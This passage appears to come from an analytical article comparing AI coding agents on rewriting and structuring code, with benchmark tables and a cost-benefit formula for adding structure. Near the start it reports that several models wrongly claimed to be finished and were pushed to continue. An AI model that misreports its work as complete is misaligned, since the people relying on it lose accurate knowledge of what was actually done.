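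Each model received the code as it stood on 17 March 2026, with no access to later repairs. The prompt called the code "vibecoded slop" and asked for a plan to rebuild it from first principles. Later instructions asked for the rewrite. Every scored the results in June 2026 against a fixed list of criteria. Passing the model's own tests counted only as supporting evidence. Two senior engineers who rewrote the same code scored 89 and 96. Claude Fable 5 scored 91, and the next model scored 63.

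| Criterion | Maximum | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear central rule and plan | 20 | 17 | 15 | 16.5 | 12.5 |
| Smaller, simpler system | 25 | 24 | 15 | 20 | 2 |
| All changes go through one path | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| No unfinished or competing parts | 17 | 13 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Evidence of correctness, with old incidents still covered | 25 | 24 | 14 | 7 | 10 |
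| Documents survive restarts | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 91 | 63 | 62.5 | 33.5 |

The result covers one codebase and one selected run per model. Test conditions also differed between models, since their later instructions varied, Fable 5 ran at a higher effort setting, and GPT-5.5 carried out a plan that Opus 4.7 had written. Grading was imprecise, as two AI graders gave Opus 4.7 scores of 29 and 38. The scores on individual criteria are even less reliable, because Every reconstructed them to match the models' totals. Fable 5's lead over the other models is large, but its ranking between the two engineers is unreliable.

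The models also had help from someone who had already recognized that the design was at fault and who pushed several of them to continue after they wrongly claimed to be finished. The blog's owner, seeing only a crash, might ask for another patch.

*CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler et al., 2026) similarly found that agents depend on direction. They did well when the researchers described a refactoring in detail, but when told only which area of code to improve, they often failed to find the change that the project's developers had chosen. Asking agents to propose a plan before editing brought them closer to the developers' choices, though a different choice isn't necessarily worse.

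### Choosing a structure unasked

Agents tend to write programs in very few files. *Evaluating LLM-Based 0-to-1 Software Generation* (2026) let models choose how to organize command-line tools. Their typical program had one to three files, while human developers divided theirs much more. That may be sensible for a small tool, which the agent can keep entirely in context, but the blog keeps growing. Newer models don't reliably choose better structures. On Snorkel AI's SlopCodeBench leaderboard, GPT-6 Sol at medium effort has an erosion of 0.79, worse than the older GPT-5.5's 0.49.

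A general request for better code may not be enough to get structural improvements. In *From Cosmetic to Structural*, Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026) told an agent running Qwen3-Coder 30B to make each of 24,620 contest programs easier to maintain. Renaming variables made up 41% of its changes in Java and 57% in Python. When the agent could also consult CodeHealth reports on specific problems, it made far more structural changes. In Java, moving part of a long function into a new one rose from 6% to 45% of its changes. The share of programs that passed their tests and ended with a better CodeHealth score rose by 21 to 26 percentage points, depending on the language.

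Some of that gain is circular, because the same score was used to guide the agent and to evaluate the result. The agent also created new coupling. In Java, cases of functions with too many inputs rose from 1,080 to 4,825, because the agent split functions without finding a clean way to pass data between the pieces.

Agents also copy the structure they find. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined six small choices that don't affect whether a program works, such as whether to send an identifier as a number or as text. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Sol, shared the same preferences when they had no code to imitate. When all the existing code did the opposite, they followed the code in 359 of 360 trials. The prompt had told them to respect existing conventions, which makes this result less surprising.

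The agents mostly copied code that handled the same kind of data. Three examples in such code led them to adopt a pattern 96% of the time, compared with 4% when the examples were in code for a neighbouring feature. If architecture works the same way, a badly organized comments module will shape every later change to comments, however clean the posts module is. A written instruction can prevent this copying. When given a rule that explicitly took priority over existing code, two of the models produced working code in the requested style in 59 of 60 trials, compared with 38 of 60 when they had only an example.

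### Libraries that agents design for other agents

LibraryDesignBench tests design more directly. Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, asked models to write libraries, which are collections of reusable code, for 15 purposes such as reading command-line options. The instructions listed what each library had to do but left its design open. Three less capable agents then used it to write programs for 242 problems. Each program's score is

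score = q² × ρ

where q is the share of tests it passes and ρ is its simplicity compared with an expert's solution, up to a maximum of 1. A program that passes 80% of its tests and is as simple as the expert's scores 0.64. One that passes every test but is 1.5 times as large and complex scores 0.67. The table shows averages, with scores and simplicity multiplied by 100.

| Author of the library | Score | Tests passed | Simplicity | Cost of library | Cost per program |
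|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 86.6% | 64.5 | $9.62 | $0.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.5 | 86.1% | 62.7 | $14.81 | $0.20 |
| People | 46.6 | 85.4% | 61.5 | – | $0.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45.1 | 85.7% | 58.7 | $3.63 | $0.16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.2 | 84.9% | 42.0 | $0.31 | $0.18 |
| No library | 34.4 | 86.4% | 46.3 | – | $0.10 |

The best models designed libraries at least as useful to other agents as established ones. But in 11 of the 15 tasks the designs reproduced the main ideas of the established library, which the models had probably seen in training. Models would have no established library to copy for the rules of a particular blog.

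The designs were also often too rigid. Orlanski and colleagues examined a sample of programs that were longer than the expert's and failed some tests. They attributed 64% of the excess code to inflexible or awkward interfaces and only 14% to missing features. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 44.1 to 46.4 when it had to sketch programs that would use its library before designing the library, and then test the design with other agents.

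As in Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment, better structure hardly affected correctness. Agents passed about as many tests with no library as with the best one, though they wrote more code without one. The benchmark doesn't measure whether the simpler programs are easier to change later.

### Preserving behaviour during a redesign

Restructuring gives an agent more chances to break working code. In Hagatulah and colleagues' experiment, the CodeHealth reports lowered the share of programs that still passed their tests by 2.3 percentage points in C++, 3.7 in Python and 8.6 in Java. The harm was greatest in the code that most needed restructuring. Below a CodeHealth of roughly 5 to 7, depending on the language, the reports made the agent less likely to produce a working improvement. A stronger agent would probably do better, especially since this one couldn't see the tests and seldom ran its own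 code.

Running the code doesn't always help, however. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes "coupling breaks", in which an agent edits code that handles every input and the program then rejects valid inputs for other features. Fifteen occurred in long runs where a main agent shared the work with subagents. In 14, the agent had tested its edit, but never with an input that the edited program rejected.

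Dividing the work into modules introduced a different fault, and it helps only if someone checks that the modules work together. In one program, the main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. Two of the libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, but no agent had provided it.

In Every's benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 20 out of 25 for simplifying Proof but only 7 out of 25 for showing that the new version was correct. Fable 5 scored 24 on both, so a strong model can do both. But Proof's code came with details of a past outage, and Fable 5 had instructions to run test suites and compare every stated rule with the code. The blog has no such records, so a full rewrite may reintroduce problems that the agent fixed months ago.

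Stronger models therefore weaken the case for having people design the code's structure, but the models still need a way to determine which behaviour to keep. SWE-Maintain also supports this view, since inherited code there did little measurable harm once it passed the earlier tests.

### When structure is worth its cost

Structure requires extra tokens, time and attention. The CodeHealth reports made each refactoring use three to five times as many tokens. In LibraryDesignBench, even a program that used Opus 5.5's library cost about 75% more to write than one without a library, partly because agents had to read the library first. Written specifications also slowed the agent down in Taghavi and Bhavani's experiment, and having a person review designs or approve rule changes adds more delay.

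Cleaning up code can take many later changes to save tokens overall. Suppose a clean-up uses as many tokens as five ordinary changes and reduces the tokens needed for each later change by 7%, roughly the saving that Trivedi and Schmitt found. It then takes about 70 changes to recover the tokens used, if the code stays clean.

Avoided faults can matter much more. Extra structure and checks are worth paying for if

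N × (s + d × L) > C

where N is the number of future changes, s is the saving on each change, d is the reduction in the chance of a serious fault per change, L is the loss from such a fault, and C is the total extra cost. Suppose the measures cost $300 over 20 changes, save nothing on each change, and lower the risk of a serious fault from 3% to 1%. They prevent 0.4 faults on average. In a throwaway prototype, where a fault wastes $20 of the owner's time, that is worth $8. In a payment system, where a fault leads to $10,000 in refunds and repairs, it is worth $4,000.

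These numbers are invented, and d is the hardest to estimate. The controlled experiments give little reason to think that tidier code alone would reduce faults much with a strong model. Tests and database rules reduce them more directly. For example, if the blog starts selling subscriptions, a browser might send the same payment request twice. A database rule that allows only one charge per order would stop the second charge, even if the surrounding code is messy.

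Code structure can make such protection cheaper. If all the code that charges readers is in one module, and nothing else can reach the payment service, the owner can pay a programmer to review only changes to that module. The agent can keep changing the blog's colours and layout without review. Even that boundary is probably not worth the trouble in a prototype that the owner will delete next week, as long as it handles no real payments or personal data.
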